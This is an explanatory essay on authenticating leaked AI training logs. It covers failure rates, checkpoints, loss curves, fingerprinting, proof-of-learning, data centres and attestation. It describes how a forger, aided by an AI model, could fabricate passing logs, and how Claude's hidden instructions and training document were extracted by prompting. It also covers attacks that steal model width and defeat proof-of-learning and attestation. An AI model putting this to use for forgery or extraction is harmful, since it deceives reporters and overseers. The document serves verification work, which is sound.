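Failure rates vary a great deal, so an examiner shouldn't rely on Llama 3 alone. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers from a later job at Meta. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives a typical chip 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, and *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of one failure every 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 chips. Scaled to 8,000 chips and 30 days, the published rates give:

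| Basis for the rate | Expected interruptions |
|---|---|
| Typical chip lifetimes, *FFTrainer* | 58 to 72 |
| Meta's later job, Salpekar and colleagues | 69 |
| Llama 3 | 114 |
| Solar Open's cluster, Lablup | 147 |
| OPT-175B | About 420 |
| Meta's 1,024-chip jobs, *TrainMover* | About 710 |

The type of chip explains some of the spread. *TrainMover* cites evidence that H100s last twice as long between failures as A100s, and *SIGMA* (2025) describes frequent disruptions on newly introduced chips. The spread also depends on what counts as a failure. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a ByteDance system that detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 chips. Most of these were clearly minor, since the system kept training productive 97% of the time.

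*Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) reports the lowest published rate, with an average of four days between hardware failures and one unbroken session of 288 hours. At that rate, a 30-day run should have seven or eight failures, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 1,800 if failures were independent. A month-long log from thousands of chips is therefore suspect if it shows no interruptions, but not if it shows 40 instead of 114.

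A log can also lack restarts because the system keeps training through failures. Salpekar and colleagues divide a job into groups of several thousand chips. When a chip fails, only its group restarts and the others keep training. The step numbers then continue without a break, but the amount of text per step should fall while the group is missing.

The pattern of failures is harder to fake than their number. In Lablup's data, one machine failed three times in six weeks and another twice in a day. Three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times a machine was left out of a job. Automatic restarts came a median of 11 minutes after a stop, and manual restarts came after 0 to 430 minutes. After 25 hours of successful training, one job failed 30 times in a row. A forger who spread the failures evenly across machines and dates would produce an implausibly regular log.

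### Saved copies of the model

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model from which training can resume. After a failure, the step numbers in the log should return to the last checkpoint, and the steps since then should appear again. If the log instead continues from the exact step where the machine failed, the examiner should find out how that was possible.

Solar Open's checkpoints came at a median interval of 133.5 minutes for most of the run. A failure at a random moment should therefore lose about 67 minutes of work, and Lablup measured an average loss of 59. The interval isn't the one a textbook would recommend. A standard formula gives the best interval as

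√(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving a checkpoint takes 18 seconds and failures come 56.2 hours apart on average, the textbook formula gives an interval of 45 minutes between checkpoints, a third of the real interval. A log in which everything matches the textbook may deserve a little more suspicion, because real engineers often leave settings as they are.

The size of a checkpoint can also be checked against the model's parameter count. Training software commonly stores about 12 bytes for each parameter, 4 for the parameter itself and 8 for running averages that guide its next adjustments. At that rate, Solar Open's 102 billion parameters would take up 1,224 gigabytes, close to the 1,295 that Lablup measured. Checkpoint size is calculated from all of a sparse model's parameters, while running time is calculated from only the active ones, so a forger who understands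 one calculation may get the other wrong.

Microsoft designed its system so that repeating a step on the same hardware gives exactly the same result, and its engineers compare repeated steps with the earlier record after a restart. In a log from such a system, the repeated losses should match to the last digit. Most other systems produce small differences, so an exact match in one of their logs would suggest that someone had copied and pasted the lines.

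### Checking the cluster configuration

Large training jobs divide the work in several ways at once, and the numbers of parts have to multiply to the number of chips. Llama 3's main setup split each calculation among 8 chips, divided the model's layers into 16 stages, and ran 128 copies of this arrangement on different text, for a total of 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips. Each copy processed 16 passages of 8,192 tokens per step, so all the copies together processed 128 × 16 × 8,192 tokens, or about 16.8 million. The Llama 3 paper lists 16 million.

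The physical layout described in a file must also be possible. Meta put eight H100 chips in each server, two servers in each rack, and 192 racks in each group of 3,072 chips. Eight groups made a cluster of about 24,000 chips, of which Llama 3 used up to 16,384. A file that listed 12 chips in each of these servers would be wrong. But an unusual number can be correct. Racks of GB200s hold 72 chips, but Microsoft used only 64 in each and kept the other eight as spares.

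A change of hardware can force a change in batch size, which a forger who invented the hardware change could easily forget. The Marin project trained its 32-billion-parameter model on four groups of spare Google chips and lost one group at step 18,500. It then cut the batch from 8,192 passages to 7,680, because 8,192 does not divide evenly by three. At step 21,010 it moved the run to different chips and returned the batch to 8,192. With those changes included, the first 80,000 steps add up to 2.679 trillion tokens, which matches the total Marin reports.

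Software versions can date a file, as the Calibri typeface dated the Pakistani trust deed. Lablup lists a version of PyTorch, a common programming library for AI, whose name includes the date 30 August 2025. A log from July 2025 could not contain that version. As with Calibri, though, early access to test versions can explain a gap of a few weeks between a file's date and a version's public release.

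Different programs also record the same moment separately. In a training folder that a user uploaded to Hugging Face, one file name contains 1766501418 and another contains 20251223_145018. The first number counts the seconds since the start of 1970 and converts to 14:50:18 on 23 December 2025 in universal time, which matches the other file name to the second. A forger would have to change both timestamps. A difference of whole hours usually isn't suspicious, because programs use different time zones.

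Power records have to match the number of chips. An H100 in Meta's servers draws up to 700 watts, so 16,384 of them need about 11.5 megawatts at full load, not counting cooling and other equipment. Power use should drop when the chips pause together. Meta also found that training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day because the chips slowed in the midday heat. A forger might not think to include this variation, but a genuine log from a better-cooled building could also lack it.

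### The shape of the loss curve

The loss normally falls quickly at first and then more slowly. *Scaling laws* are formulas, fitted to smaller runs, that predict the final loss of a larger one. Suppose a leak includes three runs by the same team that used 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations and ended with losses of 2.50, 2.20 and 1.99. If no amount of computing could bring the loss below 1.50, the runs ended 1.00, 0.70 and 0.49 above that floor, so each tenfold increase in operations cut the gap by 30%. A run with 10²⁴ operations should then end at about 1.84. If its log ends at 1.60, the team must have changed something important, or the log is wrong.

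These predictions can be very accurate. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reproduces Marin's description of a forecast, registered in advance, that came within 0.2% of a large run's final loss. But Marin knew its own data and methods. In a simulation, *Conformalized Scaling Laws* tested predictions beyond the range of the smaller runs, and intervals that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so only 61% of the time. A moderate gap between the predicted and logged loss is therefore only weak evidence that a log is fake.

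Comparing losses between companies is harder still, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Llama 3's tokens average 3.94 characters of English, compared with 3.17 for Llama 2's. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model that predicted each character equally well would have a loss per token about 24% higher with Llama 3's tokens.

A real curve also has noise and often has spikes. Microsoft's unsmoothed curve shows several early spikes, and the model recovered from them without help. Marin's spikes became so bad after 70,000 steps that the team had to change the model's design. Llama 3 had few spikes, so their absence isn't suspicious. The order of events is a better test. In Marin's run, unusually large adjustments to the parameters always came before the spikes in loss, a pattern that a forger would miss by adding spikes only to the loss column.

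Some genuine loss curves look spliced. Near step 190,000 of one Marin run, the training loss shifted abruptly and never returned to its earlier level, although the model did no worse on separate test text. The team traced the shift to poor shuffling of the training data, then retrained from step 160,000. Two authentic records with different losses therefore exist for steps 160,000 to 192,000. A reporter who received them from two different leakers might have concluded that one was forged.

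### Forging a log that passes

The main weakness of these checks is that their formulas are public, so a competent forger can work backwards from them. The forger chooses a model and a cluster, calculates the step time from a believable MFU, generates random failures at a published rate, and shows the run resuming from the last checkpoint after each one. An AI model can, in minutes, write a program that does this and adds noise, repeat failures and slow steps.

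Published research provides better tools than the simple rule. *MoFa* (2025) models training performance, including recovery from failures. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) correctly predicted how four configurations would rank by efficiency. Both papers are meant for engineers planning real runs, but a forger could use the same methods to choose numbers that an expert would accept.

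A forger can also start from a real log. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) collects public logbooks, and Marin's curves are online, where anyone can copy and relabel them. An examiner should therefore compare a leaked curve with the published ones, though the forger can stretch the curve and add new noise to hide the match.

Training a small model and changing the model's name in the log is harder to detect, because no public copy of the log exists. The small run in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* took 790 chip-hours, which would cost about €3,200 at €4 per chip-hour. The forger gets a log with real spikes, noise and slow steps, then edits the model size, chip count and loss. The noise in the loss might reveal the forgery, because averaging over a larger batch smooths the loss. That run used about 2 million tokens per step, so its step-to-step noise should be roughly three times as large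 as in a run with 16.8 million. But a forger who knows this can reduce the noise to match.

A leak is harder to forge when it contains more kinds of record. Lablup collected about 751 measurements from each part of its cluster every 30 seconds, which produced 126 gigabytes in 55 days. When a chip failed, the processor's activity, the storage traffic and the list of running programs changed at the same moment. A forger would have to simulate all of these together, and he has few public examples to learn from. But leakers seldom take that much data, and a forger can supply just the log.

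An insider can forge a log with almost no simulation by taking a genuine one and changing only the model's name. The speeds, failures and checkpoints remain correct because they came from a real run, so none of the checks on the numbers will expose the change.

Failing these checks is much stronger evidence than passing them, but only after the examiner has ruled out innocent explanations. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of genuine logs and 40% of forged ones fail at first, often because the model was sparse or the log was incomplete. A forged log is then only twice as likely to fail as a genuine one. Suppose that after the examiner has looked into the explanations, 1% of genuine logs and 30% of forged ones still fail. A forged log is now 30 times as likely to fail as a genuine one, so an unexplained failure lowers a 20% chance that the log is genuine to less than 1%. If the log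 passes, or its failure has a good explanation, that chance rises from 20% to only 26%.

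## Checking AI records against models, data centres and people

A forged training log can pass every numerical check and still conflict with the model it supposedly describes. If the company has released that model, anyone can compare the two, and a forger can't alter the copies that other people already have.

### What a released model reveals

When a company lets people download a model, an examiner can count its layers and parameters and compare them with a leaked configuration. If they differ, the examiner needs to find out why, since the configuration may describe an earlier version. A match is weak evidence if the model came out before the leak, because a forger could have copied the figures from it.

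Most of the strongest models are available only as paid services, but outsiders can sometimes measure parts of these too. To choose the next token, a model produces an internal list of numbers and multiplies it by a fixed table to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the internal list has 2,048 numbers, every list of scores is a mixture of the same 2,048 patterns, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Someone who collects more than 2,048 lists of scores can calculate the number of patterns, and so the length of the internal list, which is called the model's width. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method to find the width of two older OpenAI models for under $20. OpenAI then changed its service to make the attack harder. Even where the method works, a match between the measured width and the one in a leaked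 record is only modest evidence that the record is authentic, because engineers like round numbers such as 4,096 or 8,192, which a forger might well guess.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their models' losses. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released its figures on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic's chief science officer replied with its own on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's loss falls from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, and is the same, 0.279, for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. A leaked log showing that 3.7 Sonnet had its own pretraining run and a much lower loss than 3.5 Sonnet would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

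An examiner can't compare these figures directly with the loss column in a log, because the log records the loss on the training text. The two companies' figures aren't comparable with each other either. OpenAI's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.761, three times Anthropic's for Fable 5.2, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the companies measure loss on different data. An internal table of Claude's losses that leaked in October would now be easy to authenticate, but one that appears next month could have been copied from Kaplan's chart.

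### The Huawei Pangu dispute

A *model fingerprint* is a measurable trait of a model's weights or outputs that shows which model it derives from. A fingerprint could support or contradict a leaked record that describes how a company built its model from a competitor's.

The best-known public argument over a fingerprint concerns Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model that Huawei released on 30 June 2025. Four days later an anonymous account called HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper compared Pangu with other models, including Qwen 2.5 14B from the Chinese company Alibaba, in four steps:

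1. Take the four tables of numbers in each layer that control attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others.
2. Calculate each table's standard deviation, which measures how widely its numbers are spread.
3. Rescale the results so that a model's overall size doesn't matter. Each type of table now has one number per layer, which together form a curve from the first layer to the last.
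4. Calculate how closely two models' curves correlate, with 1 meaning an identical shape.

The idea is that further training changes these curves only slightly, so a model built on another one should have similar curves. TMTPost (2025) reports a correlation of 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen, and that the author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. HonestAGI later deleted the analysis from GitHub, though The Decoder notes that an archived copy survives. The author's anonymity matters less here than in most leaks, because anyone can download both models and repeat the calculation.

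Whether 0.927 is high depends on how alike unrelated models are. A GitHub reply posted in the Pangu team's name used the same method to compare Baichuan2-13B, a model from another Chinese company, with three others. The reported correlations were 0.87 with an older Qwen model, 0.86 with Qwen 2.5 14B and 0.84 with Pangu. If those figures are right, much of the similarity is common to models of this general design.

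Choosing the closest match also inflates the result. The paper lists 14 models, so Pangu had 13 possible matches. If each unrelated model had a 5% chance of reaching 0.927, the chance that at least one of the 13 would do so is 49% (1 − 0.95¹³). Nine of the 13 are Qwen models and probably resemble one another, so the chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

HonestAGI also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's code that named Alibaba's Qwen team. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some Qwen code, which the open licence allows. It is weak evidence that Huawei also reused Qwen's weights, because a team that trained its own model with borrowed code would have left the same notice.

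Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged using other open-source code. The denial addresses the specific accusation, but releasing early checkpoints from the training run would have made it more persuasive.

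Soon afterwards, someone claiming to belong to the Pangu team posted a long anonymous letter on GitHub. The writer named managers, used internal nicknames for teams, and accused a rival group at the lab of building Pangu models on other companies' work. The most detailed accusation concerned an earlier model with 135 billion parameters. The names and nicknames are fairly good evidence that the writer had worked at Huawei, but an employee with a grudge would have known them too. The letter also appeared after HonestAGI's result became famous, so it may not be independent of that result.

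*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), by Sally Zhu and colleagues, describes a sounder way to compare weights. The units inside a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the model does. If two models started from separate random numbers, unit 17 in one should resemble unit 17 in the other no more than it resembles any other unit. The examiner shuffles one model's units 99 times and measures its similarity to the other model each time. For models that started separately, the original order would match more closely than all 99 shuffles only 1 time in 100. The test gave the right answer for all 210 pairs among 21 models. However, it needs models with the same structure, so it can't compare Pangu, which is sparse, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which is not. For such pairs the researchers offer a looser version without exact probabilities.

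Nobody seems to have settled the Pangu dispute in public. Even a conclusive fingerprint would show only that the weights are related. A forger who had read HonestAGI's paper could write a fake Huawei log in which the first step was loading Qwen's weights, and the fingerprint would be consistent with it.

### Miqu and the text extracted from Claude

In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the French company Mistral then offered only as a paid service. The resemblance was reasonable evidence of a connection, but someone could also have produced it by training another model on Mistral Medium's answers.

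On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked Miqu. He described it as an old model that Mistral had trained starting from Llama 2, Meta's open model. Those who had guessed that Miqu came from Mistral were right, though some had mistaken it for the current Mistral Medium. Outsiders could have linked Miqu to Llama 2 by comparing weights, since anyone could download Llama 2, but they could not have linked it to Mistral this way because they had no comparable Mistral weights.

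Mensch also said that the leaked copy was quantised and watermarked. *Quantising* a model means rounding its weights to save space. This changes the file's hash completely but leaves the values close to the originals, so an examiner should compare the values of leaked weights as well as the hashes.

An internal document can also leak through the model. In November 2025 Richard Weiss, a user of the forum LessWrong, asked Claude Opus 4.5 for its hidden instructions and found a reference to a section called "soul_overview" in the reply. He then gave several copies of the model the beginning of the text, kept the continuation that most of them produced, and repeated the process until he had thousands of words of guidance on how Claude should behave.

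Language models often invent documents, and copies of one model can invent the same document, so agreement between copies did not independently confirm that a document was real. Long passages that recurred almost word for word were better evidence, because that is typical of memorised text. But memorisation alone could not show that Anthropic had written the text or trained Claude on it deliberately.

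Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed in early December that the text was based on a real document and that the company had used it in training. She added that such extractions were mostly faithful but not always accurate. Her confirmation authenticates the document as a whole, but a reporter basing a story on one sentence would still have needed to check it against Anthropic's own copy.

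### Repeating part of a training run

The most direct test of a training log is to repeat part of the training. The checker resumes from a saved checkpoint and trains to the next one, using the same text in the same order as the original run. She also needs the original *random seeds*, the starting numbers from which the software derives its random choices. She then compares the new weights with the saved ones, and the new losses with those in the log.

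The results seldom match exactly, because computers round their calculations and chips don't always add numbers in the same order. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 gets 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and the same happens if it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The checker therefore has to accept small differences, and a forger can try to keep the discrepancies in a fake record small enough to be accepted.

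Repeating a short stretch of a training run is affordable. In the earlier example of a 400-billion-parameter model on 16,384 chips, 1,000 steps of 5.9 seconds each take about 27,000 chip-hours. At €4 per chip-hour, that costs roughly €107,000, about a thousandth of the cost of the whole run. A checker with 128 chips would need about nine days.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Hengrui Jia and colleagues, turned this idea into a formal procedure for proving that a developer trained a model. The developer keeps checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. The checker repeats the stretches of training in which the weights changed most, because a forger who skipped the training would presumably need some implausibly large jumps in the weights between checkpoints. The researchers expected a forgery to take at least as much work as honest training.

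Researchers soon found forgeries that took less computation. In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Rui Zhang and colleagues made tiny changes to the training examples so that each false checkpoint appeared to lead to the next. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), a group that included several of the original researchers filled the record with steps so small that each fell within the checker's tolerance.

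In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud closed some of these gaps. Their method requires the developer to derive the random seeds from a hash of the training data, which prevents the developer from trying different seeds until a forgery works. They also use the fact that a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than text it has yet to see. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the text that supposedly came just before it, the record is suspect. Their tests caught every attack on proof-of-learning published at the time, but the models they tested were far smaller than today's, and a developer could still hide a small amount of extra data.

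*Verde* (2025), by Arasu Arun and colleagues, reduces the rounding problem by fixing the order of additions, so that different types of chip give identical results. If two parties disagree about a run, a referee finds the first step at which their records differ and recalculates only part of that step. The referee halves the range of steps in each round, so finding one step among a million takes about 20 rounds. A system as exactly repeatable as Microsoft's would also leave almost no rounding tolerance for a forger to exploit.

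These methods assume that the developer cooperates, and a leak rarely contains the material they require. At 12 bytes per parameter, one checkpoint of the example model takes up 4.8 terabytes, nearly twice the size of the Panama Papers. The checker also needs the training text, the exact code and the random seeds. A leaker can carry the log out on a memory stick, or photograph part of it, but would struggle to remove the other material unnoticed.

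### Data centres, power and chips

Large training runs need large data centres, which outsiders can see. Epoch AI estimates their size from satellite images, permits and company statements. It tracks 96 of the largest AI sites, 76 operating and 20 under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*.

One way to estimate how many chips a data centre can support is to count its cooling units. In an invented example, an image shows 200 units, each able to cool equipment drawing between 1 and 1.5 megawatts, so the site can support 200 to 300 megawatts. If each chip and its share of the other equipment draws between 1.2 and 1.5 kilowatts, the site can support between 133,000 chips (200 megawatts ÷ 1.5 kilowatts) and 250,000 (300 megawatts ÷ 1.2 kilowatts). Two modest uncertainties therefore make the upper estimate almost twice the lower one.

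A leaked configuration that put 600,000 such chips at that site would be very hard to believe, but one that listed 40,000 would be possible, because a job can use part of a building. The images therefore set an upper limit on the size of a job and are much less useful for detecting a forged record of a small one.

Permits and thermal images provide other evidence. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed the gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis with a thermal camera and found 33 giving off heat. The city's mayor had said only 15 were on. A thermal image shows which turbines were running on one day, but not what the chips were calculating.

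Paperwork for an AI company's data centre may carry other companies' names. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a site where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The site's projected capacity for late 2028 is 5,104,000 "H100-equivalents", a measure of computing speed, not a count of chips. About 2 million GB200s, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, would provide the same capacity. A reporter who compared a leaked chip count with the larger number might wrongly reject the leaked record. The larger number is also a forecast two years ahead, so its four significant digits make it look more precise than it is.

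Contracts to buy or rent chips are sometimes public too. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) mapped Anthropic's computing commitments to work out its future power use and emissions. Such commitments mostly concern capacity that doesn't exist yet, so they are more useful for judging whether a leaked plan is plausible than for checking whether a past training run took place.

Outsiders' estimates of individual training runs are much rougher than their estimates of buildings. Epoch AI has graded those in its model database as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning it is 90% sure that they are within a factor of 3, 10 or 30 respectively. OpenAI, for example, had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-5 or GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* therefore argued from the company's priorities and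 deadlines that GPT-5 had used less, because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training.

Kaplan's article gives reason to be cautious about such estimates. He wrote that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude have typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If someone had leaked a Claude log in October showing 6 × 10²⁵ operations, when the public estimate for the model was 3 × 10²⁶, a reporter would probably have counted the fivefold gap against the log. But the estimate could easily have been wrong instead.

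Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a page of short posts on LessWrong, that the largest ones may have used more. Outsiders also can't check the statement. But it doesn't look self-serving. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for their strictest duties, and according to 机器之心, Anthropic wants that threshold cut to 10²⁵.

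A company's total spending on computing is a poor guide to the size of a training run. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's computing bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10²⁶ operations at 40% model FLOP utilisation (MFU) would take about 70 million H100-hours. At $4 an hour, it would cost $280 million, less than 3% of that bill. The rest can pay for experiments, other training and answering customers.

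Size limits also become less useful as sites grow. The planned New Mexico site could in theory perform 10²⁶ operations in about 14 hours, so nobody could use a satellite image to reject a leaked log that records that many operations.

### Former staff, suppliers and embedded evaluators

An engineer who worked on a training run can check parts of a log that no outsider can. Before showing her anything, a reporter could ask her what went wrong in the third week and then see whether the log has restarts on those days. If she now works for a competitor, as many former AI researchers do, she may have a motive to confirm a damaging record.

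Suppliers also keep records. A cloud company that rents out 16,384 chips for 64 days will bill its customer for about 25 million chip-hours, and it will probably have logged the failed machines so it could repair them. At the New Mexico site, both Oracle and OpenAI may have such data. A supplier's invoice is excellent corroboration because another company produced it for another purpose, but it may be hard to obtain because suppliers usually sign confidentiality agreements and don't want to lose a large customer.

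Since October 2026 a few outsiders have also worked inside the companies themselves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The published terms differ a good deal:

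| Evaluators | What they may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Internal tools, on company equipment and in its offices | Its own risk assessments, with some redactions if Anthropic requires them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Training, evaluations and internal use of models, within an agreed scope | Public reports, including the conditions and limits of its work |
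| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A few models, selected evaluations, transcripts of past runs, safety documents | Its own report, but nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes METR's arrangement, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the narrowest terms. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information and decides whether to grant requests for more access, though Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused.

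Of these, METR's staff at Anthropic are probably best placed to recognise a leaked record. They have something close to an employee's access, so they might be able to search for a training log or ask the engineers about it. At OpenAI, Transluce's staff might recognise a leaked transcript from an alignment test, but their agreed review doesn't cover cluster configurations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the programme falls far short of what the company promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but agrees that it doesn't provide the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged.

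Evaluators who recognise a leaked record may not be free to confirm it. Their job is to assess risks, and none of the published terms mentions authenticating leaks. Anthropic lists computing and training information among the things it considers too commercially sensitive to publish, and a training log consists almost entirely of such information. A reporter who asks METR about a leaked log will therefore probably get no answer, and its silence would not indicate whether the log is genuine.

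The evaluators' published reports are more promising, because a detail that appeared earlier in a leak and nowhere else is strong evidence that the leaked record was real. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings, so reporters may have to wait for this evidence. Transluce's full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could privately compare them with a leaked document.

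Evaluators could also help establish whether a leaked record is accurate without confirming that it is authentic. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. If a leaked memo contradicted such a claim, an evaluator could test the claim and publish the result. But evaluators are also among the people who could have leaked a record, and an evaluator who leaked it could not corroborate it.

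### Making future records checkable

With little extra work, AI companies could make their logs much easier to authenticate. The simplest step is to have the training software sign each hour's log, the way a mail server signs email.

A company could instead lodge a hash in advance with someone it doesn't control, such as a court, a public timestamping service, or a regulator that can already demand technical files. One hash can cover a whole run. A 64-day run has 1,536 hourly logs. The software hashes each log, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until only one hash is left. The company lodges that last hash, which reveals nothing about the contents. Someone who later leaks a single hour's log needs only 11 other hashes to show that the lodged hash covers it, because 11 rounds of pairing are enough for 1,536 logs.

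Companies have some reason to lodge hashes of their logs, since this would also help them disprove altered versions. But if a leaked log matches none of the lodged hashes, it might be a forgery or come from a run that the company never declared. And lodging a hash on time doesn't stop a company from recording false numbers in the log.

*Hardware attestation* is meant to prevent that. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip, which the chip uses to sign a statement about the software it is running. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that each chip should also occasionally store a hash of the weights it is training. Inspectors would read the hashes from a sample of chips. The developer would then have to produce training records containing weights matching those hashes, and the inspectors would repeat parts of the training to check the records.

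The sample can be small. If a company with 100,000 chips used 16,384 of them for an undeclared run, a random sample of 30 chips would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one from that run (1 − 0.836³⁰). But the scheme requires a reliable register of who owns which chips, and firmware that the owner can't alter.

The security of the keys is also in doubt. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. They also showed that an attacker could make unprotected work appear to be running under Nvidia's protection. The attack needs physical access to the machine, but that limit doesn't help here because the company outsiders want to check runs the data centre.

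Even if every log were signed, a leaker would have to take the original lines along with their signatures or hashes.

### Insider documents in proposals for AI agreements

Researchers studying how countries could verify an AI agreement have considered many of the same kinds of evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, lists whistleblowers among the methods that don't need the other country's permission, alongside satellite images and energy monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six largely independent layers of checks. Three use security features in chips or devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblower programmes.

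In such a system, an insider's document would be most useful for deciding where to inspect, which requires less proof than publishing a story. Each layer also guards against failures in the others. For example, a country that had broken its chips' attestation would still have to keep thousands of employees quiet.

Insiders are more important because recent training runs are small. On the LessWrong page, backslashN argues that Anthropic's figures are bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because a dangerous model might need fewer chips than the monitored clusters contain. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 32,500 H100s for 90 days at 40% MFU. That is still a large installation, but it is much easier to overlook than a site with millions of chips. A document from someone who worked there might be the first sign of it.

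Arms inspectors have already had to deal with forged documents. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US government gave the International Atomic Energy Agency letters that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency's experts found that one letter, dated 2000, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The agency's head told the United Nations Security Council in March 2003 that the documents were not authentic, and the invasion began later that month.
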